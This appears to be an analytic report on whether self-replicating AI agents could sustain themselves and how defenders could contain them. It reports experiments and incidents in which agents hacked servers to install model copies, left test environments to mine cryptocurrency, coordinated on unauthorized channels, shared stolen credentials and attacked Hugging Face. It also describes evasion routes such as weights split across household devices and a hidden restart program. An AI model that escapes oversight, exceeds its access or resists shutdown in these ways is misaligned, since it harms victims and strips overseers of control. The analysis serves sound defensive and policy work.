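| August 2025 | About 4,100 | Khomenko |
| October 2025 | About 5,300 | CSIS |
| April 2026 | 6,500 | Trench Art |
| May 2026 | Over 8,000 | Trench Art |
| June 2026 | 6,000 | Trench Art |
| October 2026 | 5,984 | Owl Insight |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | Owl Insight |

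The strikes probably reduced the number of drones for a time, but launches are an imperfect measure of production. Russia may launch fewer drones to save them for the winter, and it can hide a shortage by drawing on its reserve. With 6,200 drones in reserve and 6,000 more arriving each month, it could lose half its output for two months and keep launching at the same rate.

Over the longer term, growth seems to have slowed. October launches nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025 but rose only about 13% in the following year, though the counts come from different sources and may not count decoys the same way. The strikes and the switch to jets may each have contributed to the slowdown, but the strikes have not come close to ending production.

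Some targets are much easier to disable than others. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian drones vs Russian defence industrial base* (2025) explains that drones get lasting results more easily against oil refineries than against weapons plants. A refinery's units are close together and connected by processes at high pressure and temperature, so damage to one can shut down the rest.

A shortage of one material can also limit production at every assembly plant. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that leaked documents describe a planned carbon fiber plant in Tatarstan that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Shahed-type output by 78% by 2029. But manufacturers can sometimes do without the scarce material, as Russia does by making its Gerbera decoys from plywood and foam. Production may also have no central plant to attack. Denain and Rivière note that workshops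 at first made the war's small piloted drones, and that output grew to more than two million a year.

### Can designers limit replication in advance?

Designers could make self-replicating machines depend on something that people control. *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016) suggests several ways to do this, and each has weaknesses.

One way to reduce the risk of runaway growth is to make the smallest unit that can copy itself very large, perhaps a meter across instead of the size of a cell. Sitaker estimates that this would cut the risk by a factor of about a quadrillion, because the same mass of machinery would contain proportionally fewer replicators. The estimate is reasonable for random faults that arise in one unit at a time, like mutations in a cell, but it doesn't cover a flaw that every unit shares or a person who deliberately releases a replicator. Large replicators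 would still be easier to find than small ones.

Designers could also keep the building instructions out of the robots. A central transmitter would broadcast each step as the robots needed it, and switching it off would stop all construction. But a robot that had recorded the broadcasts could keep building. Freitas and Merkle note that a description of a self-replicating system often takes less than a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes, and even a cheap hobby computer has thousands of times that much memory. Someone else could also set up a second transmitter. To prevent both, designers would have to build robots that obeyed only a live, authenticated signal, and make sure every new robot had the same restriction.

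Another of Sitaker's designs uses two types of robot, each of which can build only the other. Neither type can multiply alone, but if both are present with their programs and materials, their numbers can grow exponentially. Cadotte's model had a similar result, with two agent lineages that grew together but declined when separated. The design therefore limits growth only while people keep the two types apart.

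A rare input, such as an advanced chip, limits replication as long as nobody can steal it, stockpile it or find a substitute. Robots that could take parts from other machines, as Wyder and colleagues propose, might get chips from any robot already in use. Salvage alone would not increase the total number of robots, since each chip put into one has to come out of another. But it could let an unauthorized population grow by taking chips from everyone else's robots.

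The simplest limit on replication is a step that only a person performs, such as shoveling raw material into the machine or carrying finished parts from one robot to the next. Replication stops if the person stops. But UBTech's humanoids already load and carry materials in a robot factory, and saving on wages would give an owner a reason to automate the last manual step too.

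## How close are AI agents to replacing their own losses?

In experiments, AI agents have broken into test computers and installed working AI models on them, and some of these copies have done the same to other computers. But the experiments mostly measured how well agents make new copies. They give much less evidence about how long the copies last or how fast defenders would remove them, so they can't show whether a population of agents would replace its losses.

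### Tests of separate steps

RepliBench, the AISI benchmark published in April 2025, provides an early baseline by testing the parts of replication separately. In 15 of 20 task groups, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, this was true of only nine groups.

AISI later reported that seven frontier models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto computers and keep their access afterwards. In one of the hardest tasks, Recursive Replication, an agent must deploy copies of itself across a network, and a copy is then tested on the same task. None of the models could yet perform every component.

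AISI also cautions that a model might pass every component and still fail at the whole process. Suppose replication takes ten steps and one mistake ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes all ten in 11% of attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes all ten in 60% of attempts. A modest improvement on each step can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes will do better than this calculation implies.

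Researchers also disagree about what an agent must do to count as replicating. One early study claimed that AI systems had already crossed a "self-replicating red line". *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepted that the study's system could copy its weights and scaffolding and adapt when something went wrong. But it argued that this fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which also involves acquiring resources. It suggested testing models of different abilities under controlled conditions, since even weak models might be able to copy themselves.

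### Breaking in and installing a copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, May 2026) tested the whole sequence. Each agent received a single prompt to break into a target server and set up a full copy of the model and its scaffolding there, with no help after that. Each target had one of four kinds of security flaw. One of the milestones required the new copy to answer requests, so copying the weights file was not enough.

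The last column of the table shows how many attempts an agent would need, on average, to produce one working copy.

| Agent | Model it installed | Success rate | Attempts per working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% | 5 to 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% | 1.2 |

The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one, but it was also a newer version and ran in different scaffolding, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

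An agent's reproduction number, the average number of successors each copy leaves, is its success rate multiplied by the number of attempts each copy makes before someone removes it. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B that made four attempts would leave 1.3 successors on average, so its lineage could grow. If defenders stopped it after two attempts, it would leave an average of 0.67. An agent that gets only one attempt can't average more than one successor, however skilled it is.

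Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of an open-weight model instead of themselves. The 81% figure measures how often Opus can create a Qwen agent. That agent would succeed at copying itself at Qwen's rate, which may be much lower.

An Opus agent that kept breaking into computers would be an outside source of new copies for a population of Qwen agents. Suppose Opus makes one attempt per generation and succeeds 81% of the time, while each Qwen copy makes two attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, before defenders remove it. The Qwen population would level off at about 2.4 copies, and it would die out if Anthropic cancelled the Opus agent's account.

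Palisade also found that a successful copy can repeat the process against a new target and produce more copies. This is self-replication in the strict sense, which no test of separate steps can show. Long chains of copies would still be rare if each copy had only one attempt. Three successes in a row would happen 3.6% of the time at a 33% success rate and 53% of the time at 81%.

Within 12 months, the best success rate on this test rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In the ten-step example, the success rate on each step would have to rise from about 75% to 98% for the overall rate to go from 6% to 81%.

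Zhou and Freeman cite another study in which AI agents behaved like a worm, breaking into machines across a cluster of data-center chips and copying model weights onto them. As in Palisade's experiment, the new copies had powerful hardware to run on. Owners have good reason to watch such hardware because it is expensive and in demand.

### Anthropic's tests on household devices

The largest frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters and must run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts them with small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run anywhere. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's experiments on whether such models could spread through cheap household electronics.

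In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types of device. An ordinary worm can't do this unless its programmers have prepared it for each type. But Qwen was installing a slightly smaller model, Llama3.1-8B, rather than a copy of itself, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by a security firm.

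Qwen also failed often at first, completing the setup in about 45% of first-generation attempts. Each generation left notes for the next, and the success rate in later generations reached as much as 84%. If everything else stayed the same, that would nearly double the number of successors each agent leaves, without any change to its weights. A removal rate just high enough to contain the first generation would then be far too low. Zhou and Freeman also gave Qwen a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made no measurable difference.

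In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether cheap devices could run a more capable model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so a task that required 100,000 tokens would take about three days.

These 15 boxes make up one unit because each holds only a piece of the model, and this affects the agent's persistence as well as its growth. If each box had a 1% chance per day of being unplugged or cleaned, the group would lose at least one box on 14% of days. Unless the agent kept spare copies of the pieces, each loss would stop it until it found a replacement, and a defender could interrupt it by finding a single box.

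The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. The researchers planted an AI worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

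Two simplifications made the task much easier than it would be in practice. The machines had an open port that required no login, so the agent did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The machines were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes both simplifications. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the study's conclusion that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

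### Did the agents really replicate?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left the target machines open. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register made similar criticisms. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

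Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the open port and the separate server, so the dispute is mostly about whether experiments with these limits support a warning that small models "may be months away" from self-replication.

Kurtzer is right that the eight-machine test involved no hacking. But Palisade's agents did have to break in, and Qwen3.6-27B completed the whole process in a third of attempts. Given both studies, it is hard to argue that small models can't break into machines. The studies don't show that a small model could break into a TV box and then run on it, because Palisade's copies had data-center hardware.

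In both Palisade's study and Anthropic's, researchers told the agents what to do, so neither study tested whether an agent might start replicating on its own. That gap matters a great deal if the concern is an agent acting without instructions, but less if the danger is a criminal who deliberately releases a worm, since the criminal could give it the same instructions. Agents have sometimes taken resources without permission, however. Live Science describes a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Taking resources is one part of ARA, but the agent did not need to copy itself to do it.

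The hardest objection to answer is that the agents did not replicate. In the eight-machine test, GLM-5.2, the model that did the work, stayed on one server, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman are mainly concerned with a population that has no such central point. Under Crawley and Tanaka's counting rule, a newly infected machine adds a unit only if the AI system on it can help add more units. If the small models on those machines could not continue the copying without GLM-5.2, the eight machines still counted as a single unit.

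### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models (30 billion parameters or fewer) to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. They call the date a rough estimate and say that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards.

In early December 2026 the forecast still had a few weeks left, and nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the eight-machine test with a newer small model, so it was too early to say whether the forecast was right.

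In Palisade's tests, however, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion limit, had already copied itself from end to end in May. One agent broke into the target and then launched a second agent, which installed the copy. Dividing the work this way may have helped, since Zhou and Freeman found that small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The two studies also used different targets. Whether a small model "can replicate" depends on the scaffolding and the hardware as much as on the model.

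A small model that met the forecast by matching GLM-5.2 would only have passed a simplified test in which every target was open. It would still have to get into real devices, fit on them and run fast enough to be useful. Meeting the forecast would therefore not show that small models could reliably self-replicate on commercial devices, although Red Code describes the forecast date that way.

Smaller models need less memory but are less reliable. Saxton put the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory, where the compressed model took up only 768 MB. Saxton gave it three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. An agent that made errors like this would have trouble with a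 long installation on unfamiliar hardware.

On the hardware side, the project *smolmaxxing*, by hyperionaidev, aims to run language models on the smallest devices possible. Hintze found that the leading large models can write tiny language models that replicate themselves but can do little else. A useful replicator would have to be small enough to run on common devices and capable enough to install itself on another one.

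### How fast could it spread?

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population on household devices would take days to double. Red Code reports the study's estimates that preparing devices for a model would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma.

If every unit added another every 28 hours and nobody removed any, one unit would become a million after about 20 doublings, or 23 days. At 150 hours per doubling, it would take 125 days. Removing 90% of the population would set it back by about four days at the faster rate and three weeks at the slower one, compared with two hours for the Code Red worm. People would have time to organize a response to a population that grew this slowly.

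The same figures show how quickly defenders would need to act. If a unit makes one attempt after another, its reproduction number is its average lifetime divided by the time per attempt, multiplied by the success rate. The table uses Red Code's range of times for Qwen3.5-9B and the success rates with and without inherited notes.

| Time per attempt | Success rate | R is below 1 if units last less than |
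|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 45% | 62 hours |
| 28 hours | 84% | 33 hours |
| 51 hours | 45% | 113 hours |
| 51 hours | 84% | 61 hours |

The calculation assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, that each new unit starts work immediately, and that it can always find another open device. If finding and entering devices took longer, defenders would have more time.

A company that found infected devices within a day would contain the population in all four cases. A home TV box might stay infected far longer because nobody checks it. If units lasted 30 days on average, R would be between about 6 and 22, and defenders would have to prevent 84–95% of successors. The same agent could therefore die out on a well-monitored office network but spread through people's homes.

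Thirty days may be a reasonable assumption for neglected devices, since Conficker survived on many computers for years. But an AI model running day and night uses much more computing power than Conficker did, and owners might unplug a TV box that becomes slow or hot. Nobody has measured how often this would happen.

The number of vulnerable devices affects the population's final size more than how fast it grows at first. A machine infected with Code Red could find one of 360,000 vulnerable computers in about 20 minutes by trying addresses at random. At the same scanning rate, a search would take as long as a 28-hour installation only if the number of vulnerable devices fell by a factor of 84, to about 4,300. The count would have to exclude the many household devices that can't be reached directly from the internet.

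The spread of BADBOX 2.0 shows that cheap TV boxes are often insecure, but criminals infected many of them before sale, so it doesn't show how many boxes an AI agent could break into by itself. A realistic forecast would need a count of devices that are open, reachable and powerful enough.

### What nobody has measured

The main missing measurement is the loss rate when defenders are looking for the agents. The tests by Palisade and Anthropic measured gains without a security team trying to remove the copies. RepliBench examines whether an agent can keep its access to a computer, but the success rate on that task doesn't measure how quickly a population loses agents.

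A test in version 1.5 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk management framework comes closer because it repeatedly terminates services. Such a test can show whether an agent restores what it has lost, but not how soon a real security team would notice the agent or whether the team would also close the route it used to get in.

There are reasons to expect high losses. Red Code lists several signs that defenders could look for, including large transfers of model files, unexpected traffic between devices and AI models running for long periods on consumer electronics. A large enough model file is hard to disguise as routine traffic. At the compression Saxton used, a model with eight billion parameters would be about 6 GB. These signs are only useful on networks that somebody monitors, and a population could grow on unmonitored ones.

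Agents might also find places to run where nobody would shut them down. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents that would spread by copying their personality instead of the underlying model. It mentions Moltbunker, which claims to let AI agents deploy and replicate themselves on a decentralized network with no gatekeepers. The post describes Moltbunker as a likely cryptocurrency scam but says a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year. Such a service would mainly make agents harder to shut down. They are already fairly good at using ordinary cloud providers, but those providers can close an account.

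To find out whether a population would replace its losses, researchers would have to let agents replicate on an isolated network while a separate team tried to remove them. They would record when each agent started, which agent launched it, and when and why it stopped. If 100 agents produced 40 working successors in a week and defenders removed 60 of the original agents, the population would shrink to 80. If those 80 learned from the losses and produced 70 working successors the next week, while defenders again removed 60% of the agents they started with, the population would grow to 102.

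An estimate of whether agents can replace their losses has to use gains and losses from the same environment. Palisade's 33% success rate applies to vulnerable servers with data-center chips, whose owners might notice an intruder within hours. Red Code's setup times apply to cheap devices that might go unchecked for months. An estimate that combined the high success rate on servers with the long lifetime on cheap devices would describe a population that no experiment has tested.

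## Which parts of the system can be stopped, and at what cost?

Suppose each unit in a population makes an average of 0.30 new units a day and the population loses 20% of its units a day, so it grows by 10% a day. If a defender raises losses by half, to 30%, the population stays the same size. If the defender halves production instead, to 0.15, the population shrinks by 5% a day.

Halving the production rate of 0.30 per day slows growth more than raising the loss rate of 0.20 by half, because it changes the growth rate by 0.15 rather than 0.10. Adding 0.15 to the loss rate would have the same effect as halving production, and the population would shrink by 5% a day. Production exceeds losses in any growing population, so a percentage cut in production always slows growth more than an equal percentage rise in losses. But that doesn't make production the better target, because the percentages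 don't measure how hard each change is to make.

Removing units can also shrink the population faster than cutting production does. Halving production and doubling losses both lower R from 1.5 to 0.75, but 1,000 units take about 135 days to fall below one if the defender halves production, and 66 days if the defender doubles losses. Even if production stopped completely, it would take about a month for the last unit to disappear at the original loss rate.

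The case for targeting production therefore depends on how much work each measure takes, how long its effect lasts and how many units it reaches. To get a 5% daily decline through removal alone, the defender would have to shut down 150 extra units on the first day and about 3,000 extra in all. Fixing a single flaw that accounts for half of all new units would have the same effect and would only have to be done once. But if the flaw is in ten million devices whose owners ignore updates, shutting down the 3,000 units may be easier.

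### Comparing the targets

| Target | Rate it changes | Who can act | Cost to bystanders | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes from permitted deployments | Production | The company running the agents | Low, though the company's own work slows | Gaps the company misses; agents already outside |
| Theft of weights | Production | The developer | Low | A single successful theft |
| Published weights | Production | The developer, before release | Researchers and businesses lose an open model | Copies that people already have |
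| Vulnerable devices | Production | Manufacturers and owners | Low for updates, higher for replacing devices | Owners who don't update; new flaws |
| Computing power | Both | Cloud providers, data-center owners, governments | Low for one account, severe for a whole region | Home devices; providers in other countries |
| Money and credentials | Both | Banks, payment companies, account owners | Some innocent customers lose access | New thefts; other ways to pay |
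| Communication between units | Production, if units cooperate or recruit | The company running the agents; network operators | People and permitted agents lose the channel too | A new channel; agents that can work alone |

A permitted deployment that AI agents escape from is often the easiest source of new agents to shut off, because one company controls it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken in. OpenAI's tests had launched the agents, so they had not copied themselves. Hugging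 Face could block the routes they used, but only OpenAI could stop the tests.

Weights have to be protected before anyone steals them, because a thief who gets one copy can make more. Companies differ widely in how much protection they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the security measures in 12 AI companies' safety frameworks, with results from 0% to 74%. xAI and Naver scored 0%, and Meta scored 10%. These scores are based on what the companies have written down, so a company with a low score may have better security than its framework describes, though outsiders would have little reason to rely on it.

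*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes containing an AI at its source from stopping it when it tries to do harm. Containment at the source fails once a capable model is public, because a careless or malicious user can run it without the developer's safeguards. Withholding the next model can still keep production of new copies from rising, since a better model would succeed in more of its attempts to spread. However, everyone who would have put that model to good use would lose its benefits.

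Patching devices limits how large the population can grow. But if agents need a day or more to set themselves up on each device, patching does little to slow them until vulnerable devices become very hard to find.

Cutting off computing power removes existing agents and leaves fewer places to start new ones. The harm this does depends on how precisely defenders can target the shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system operating outside human control might depend on, ordered roughly from least to most harmful to shut down: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and electric power. The mildest of three classes of response includes closing one account or one data center. The middle class includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of networks. The most severe includes cutting power and production,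 which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

Gruetzemacher proposes that defenders use a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would do. The mildest class of measures may be enough to stop an agent that can run only in a data center. Agents on home devices could survive even measures in the middle class, which rely on the authorities being able to reach the infrastructure the agents depend on.

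Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic authorization from human-controlled infrastructure, enforced by hardware. Most limits on physical replicators restrict the making of new robots, but this one would also stop existing robots when their authorization expired.

A small drop in agents' income can cause a much larger drop in production, because agents can pay for successors only with what they have left after paying for themselves. Suppose an agent earns $26 a day, pays $20 a day for its computer and needs $20 to launch a successor. It saves $6 a day, enough for 0.30 successors. If payment companies block some of its transactions and its income falls by $3 a day, or about 12%, production halves. If its income falls below $20, it can't pay for its own computer either, so losses also rise. Agents that run on stolen computing power don't have this expense.

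Cancelling a stolen credential takes little effort and stops every agent that relies on it. But agents can share credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, one agent found exposed user credentials on the internet and posted them where the others could use them. Cancelling credentials one at a time works poorly if agents can find new ones as fast as the owners cancel the old ones.

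Defenders can shrink a population without removing any agents themselves by cutting communication between agents that depend on each other. In the earlier example of cooperating agents, a population of 1,000 grew by about 1.1% per attempt and a population of 100 shrank by 2.2%. If defenders split the 1,000 agents into ten groups of 100 that couldn't communicate with each other, all ten groups would shrink. The same split wouldn't change the growth rate of agents that work independently.

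Communication can also bring in new members. Crawley and Tanaka cite the Hugging Face attack as a case of recruitment, in which AI systems that were already running joined the population. The attack began with only some of the 700 agents, and more kept joining as it went on. OpenAI stopped this only briefly when it closed the agents' first message board in early July, because they had a new one within three days. A company can't simply forbid all messages between agents, because it may train them to work together on permitted tasks, as OpenAI does.

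### Limits on permitted agents

A company that runs agents can limit their numbers before anything goes wrong. In August 2026, Australia's industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization. It covers two ways agents might keep running after their authorization ends.

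In the milder case, a supervising agent launches subagents and then stops, but the subagents keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a supervisor should automatically shut down everything it launched. As a backup, each agent should have a limited lifespan, and the platform should cap the number of subagents and the resources they use.

The more serious case is rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The framework proposes limits on resources, population size and cumulative spending, possibly with human approval required to exceed them. It also suggests using only models that are not capable enough to replicate.

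Limits on lifespan, population size and total spending have different effects. If agents make 0.30 successors a day, a lifespan of three days holds R to 0.9, while a lifespan of four days lets it reach 1.2. A cap of 100 agents stops growth, but the population can stay at 100 indefinitely. Population pacing, the proposal to enlarge agent populations gradually, would need such a cap to enforce each step. A limit on total spending eventually ends the population. If an agent costs $20 a day to run, $10,000 pays for 500 agent-days, which is enough for 100 agents for five days or ten agents for 50.

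All of these limits fail once agents run on computers the company does not control. An agent on a stolen cloud account spends somebody else's money, and the company's software no longer counts it. Reid and colleagues therefore describe the caps as a way to contain the damage, and they place rogue replication at the edge of what a company deploying agents can address. Nobody has the authority to order agents shut down everywhere on the open internet.

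The capability limit would still work outside the company's systems, since an agent that can't replicate on one computer probably can't on another. But nobody knows exactly where to set the limit. In Palisade's tests, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in a third of attempts. A limit strict enough to exclude that model would probably exclude most of the models that companies want to use as agents.

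### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research organization RAND, examines three possible responses to a hostile AI that has already spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. These criteria excluded more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers.

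The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna.

But each explosion would produce more than three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings also weaken the pulse, tenfold if they have metal siding and no windows, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse could therefore leave many of the AI's computers intact but wreck the power grid, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first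 strike and retaliate.

The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone networks withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
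- **Domain names.** Thirteen root servers support the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, smaller exchanges and private links would still carry some of it.

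An internet shutdown mainly reduces production, because agents can't spread as easily, but it leaves existing agents running. It also makes them harder to remove, since defenders use the internet too. Suppose a shutdown cut production from 0.30 to 0.05 but also cut losses from 20% to 2% a day. Growth would slow from 10% to 3% a day, but R would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 because each agent would last longer. Defenders would have more time to respond, but the population would keep growing.

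The third option is to send out other AI systems. One proposed type, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the hostile AI, as the Reaper program did with copies of Creeper in the 1970s.

Digital vermin would be a second self-replicating population, and people would have to remove it afterwards. A built-in off switch would make that easier, but the hostile AI might find the switch and use it. A hunter may need a lot of independence to defeat a capable opponent, which would make it harder to control. However, its owners could give it whole data centers to run on, while the hostile AI might have only what it could steal. Vermeer judges these tools somewhat more likely to work than the other two options but highly speculative.

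Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, the most extreme case, so prevention and advance planning matter more. But if defenders know which data centers an AI is using, they can cut the power there, with far less harm to everyone else.

### What if some agents survive?

Defenders also have to decide when to turn what they shut down back on. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting emergency measures while the threat remains would restore the original conditions. Any surviving agents could then multiply again, as they would after a one-time cull.

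An AI that resists removal could make its surviving copies very hard to find. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when people begin to relax their controls. Nobody has reported an AI doing this, and Gruetzemacher notes that it would require long-term planning and access to many devices.

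The surest remedy is to leave the restrictions in place or replace the affected equipment, but either would be extremely expensive. It is more practical for defenders to patch the flaws and cancel the stolen accounts during a shutdown. The survivors may then be unable to multiply when service resumes.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Good measures are of little use if nobody can tell which one the situation calls for. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, to test how US decision-makers might respond. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior national security advisers.

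The scenario began with a cyberattack on robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and power and water systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

Before participants knew who was behind the attack, they favored incompatible responses. They wanted to prepare for military action if it was China, but wanted China's help to secure networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. They therefore put a high priority on being able to trace an attack to its source. An operator who finds ten stray agents on a company's servers needs launch records for much the same reason.

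Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Participants rated the government's ability to shut down selected systems as poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk or what side effects a shutdown would have. Private companies, some of them abroad, make and run most of these systems, so the government would need their cooperation. Many participants thought that an effective response to an AI that had spread widely might be nearly impossible.

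That pessimism partly reflects the scenario, in which the AI agents had spread around the world before anyone could identify them. Each run also lasted only two hours, and participants did not have to prepare. The exercise is better evidence about the gaps in current plans than about how a real incident would end. A government could fill most of those gaps in advance, for example by listing which systems to disconnect first.

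### Why owners may leave a source open

The people who can most easily close a source may also benefit from it. OpenAI benefited from its tests before the Hugging Face attack because they measured what new models could do. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board during a test. According to OpenAI, its on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

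The activity continued until July 4, when it knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, blocked the routes it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

When the evidence is unclear, people find it easier to leave a program running if it is useful, but this does not prove that OpenAI kept the tests going because they were valuable. The company says its incident response leaders did not recognize the importance of the message board at the time, though it acknowledges that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

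A company may also have a financial reason to wait. Suppose agents escape from a deployment that earns $100,000 a day, and fixing the gap they escaped through would take it offline for three days. The escaped agents do $20,000 of damage a day, of which the company pays a tenth. The $300,000 repair would pay for itself in 15 days for society as a whole, but would take 150 days to do so for the company. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would have the same financial incentive to make the repair as society does.

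Shared defenses have a similar problem, because a commercial operator has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control, as Reid and colleagues point out. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Without reliable identities, a defender may not know whom to ask to close a source. A free public service could issue identities to agents, as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites, but nobody has set one up. Operators may also hesitate to halt a shared system in an emergency, because it is unclear whether the law would protect them from claims over the interruption.

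One way around the incentive problem is to decide in advance when to stop a system. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. A company could, for example, program its systems to suspend any test in which agents open an unauthorized channel. Nobody would then have to weigh the value of the test against an ambiguous warning. If the circuit breaker fails, the system should disconnect by default. But the owner would probably still choose the threshold, and could set it too high for the breaker ever to trip.

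Automatic triggers are poorly suited to shutting down national infrastructure because a false alarm would do so much harm. People would have to decide instead, and they might delay for the same reason. Gruetzemacher therefore argues for preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that a shutdown would do less damage and leaders would be more willing to order one.

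## Would a self-sustaining population of AI agents mean loss of control?

"Loss of control" can mean that people fail to eliminate a population of AI agents, that the population grows large, or that it gains the power to override human decisions. People could fail to eliminate a population but still keep it small, and a large population could have no power to override human decisions. Evidence for one of these outcomes may therefore be weak evidence for the others.

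Computer worms show that how long a program survives can have little to do with how much damage it does. Conficker outlasted the effort to eliminate it, but it did little and slowly declined. The Morris worm of 1988 disappeared, but *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) reports that it infected some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Many of them crashed, and some institutions disconnected from the internet for days.

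| Population | Could people eliminate it? | Could people keep it small? | Did it override human decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes, within days | Not on the first day | No, though it crashed computers |
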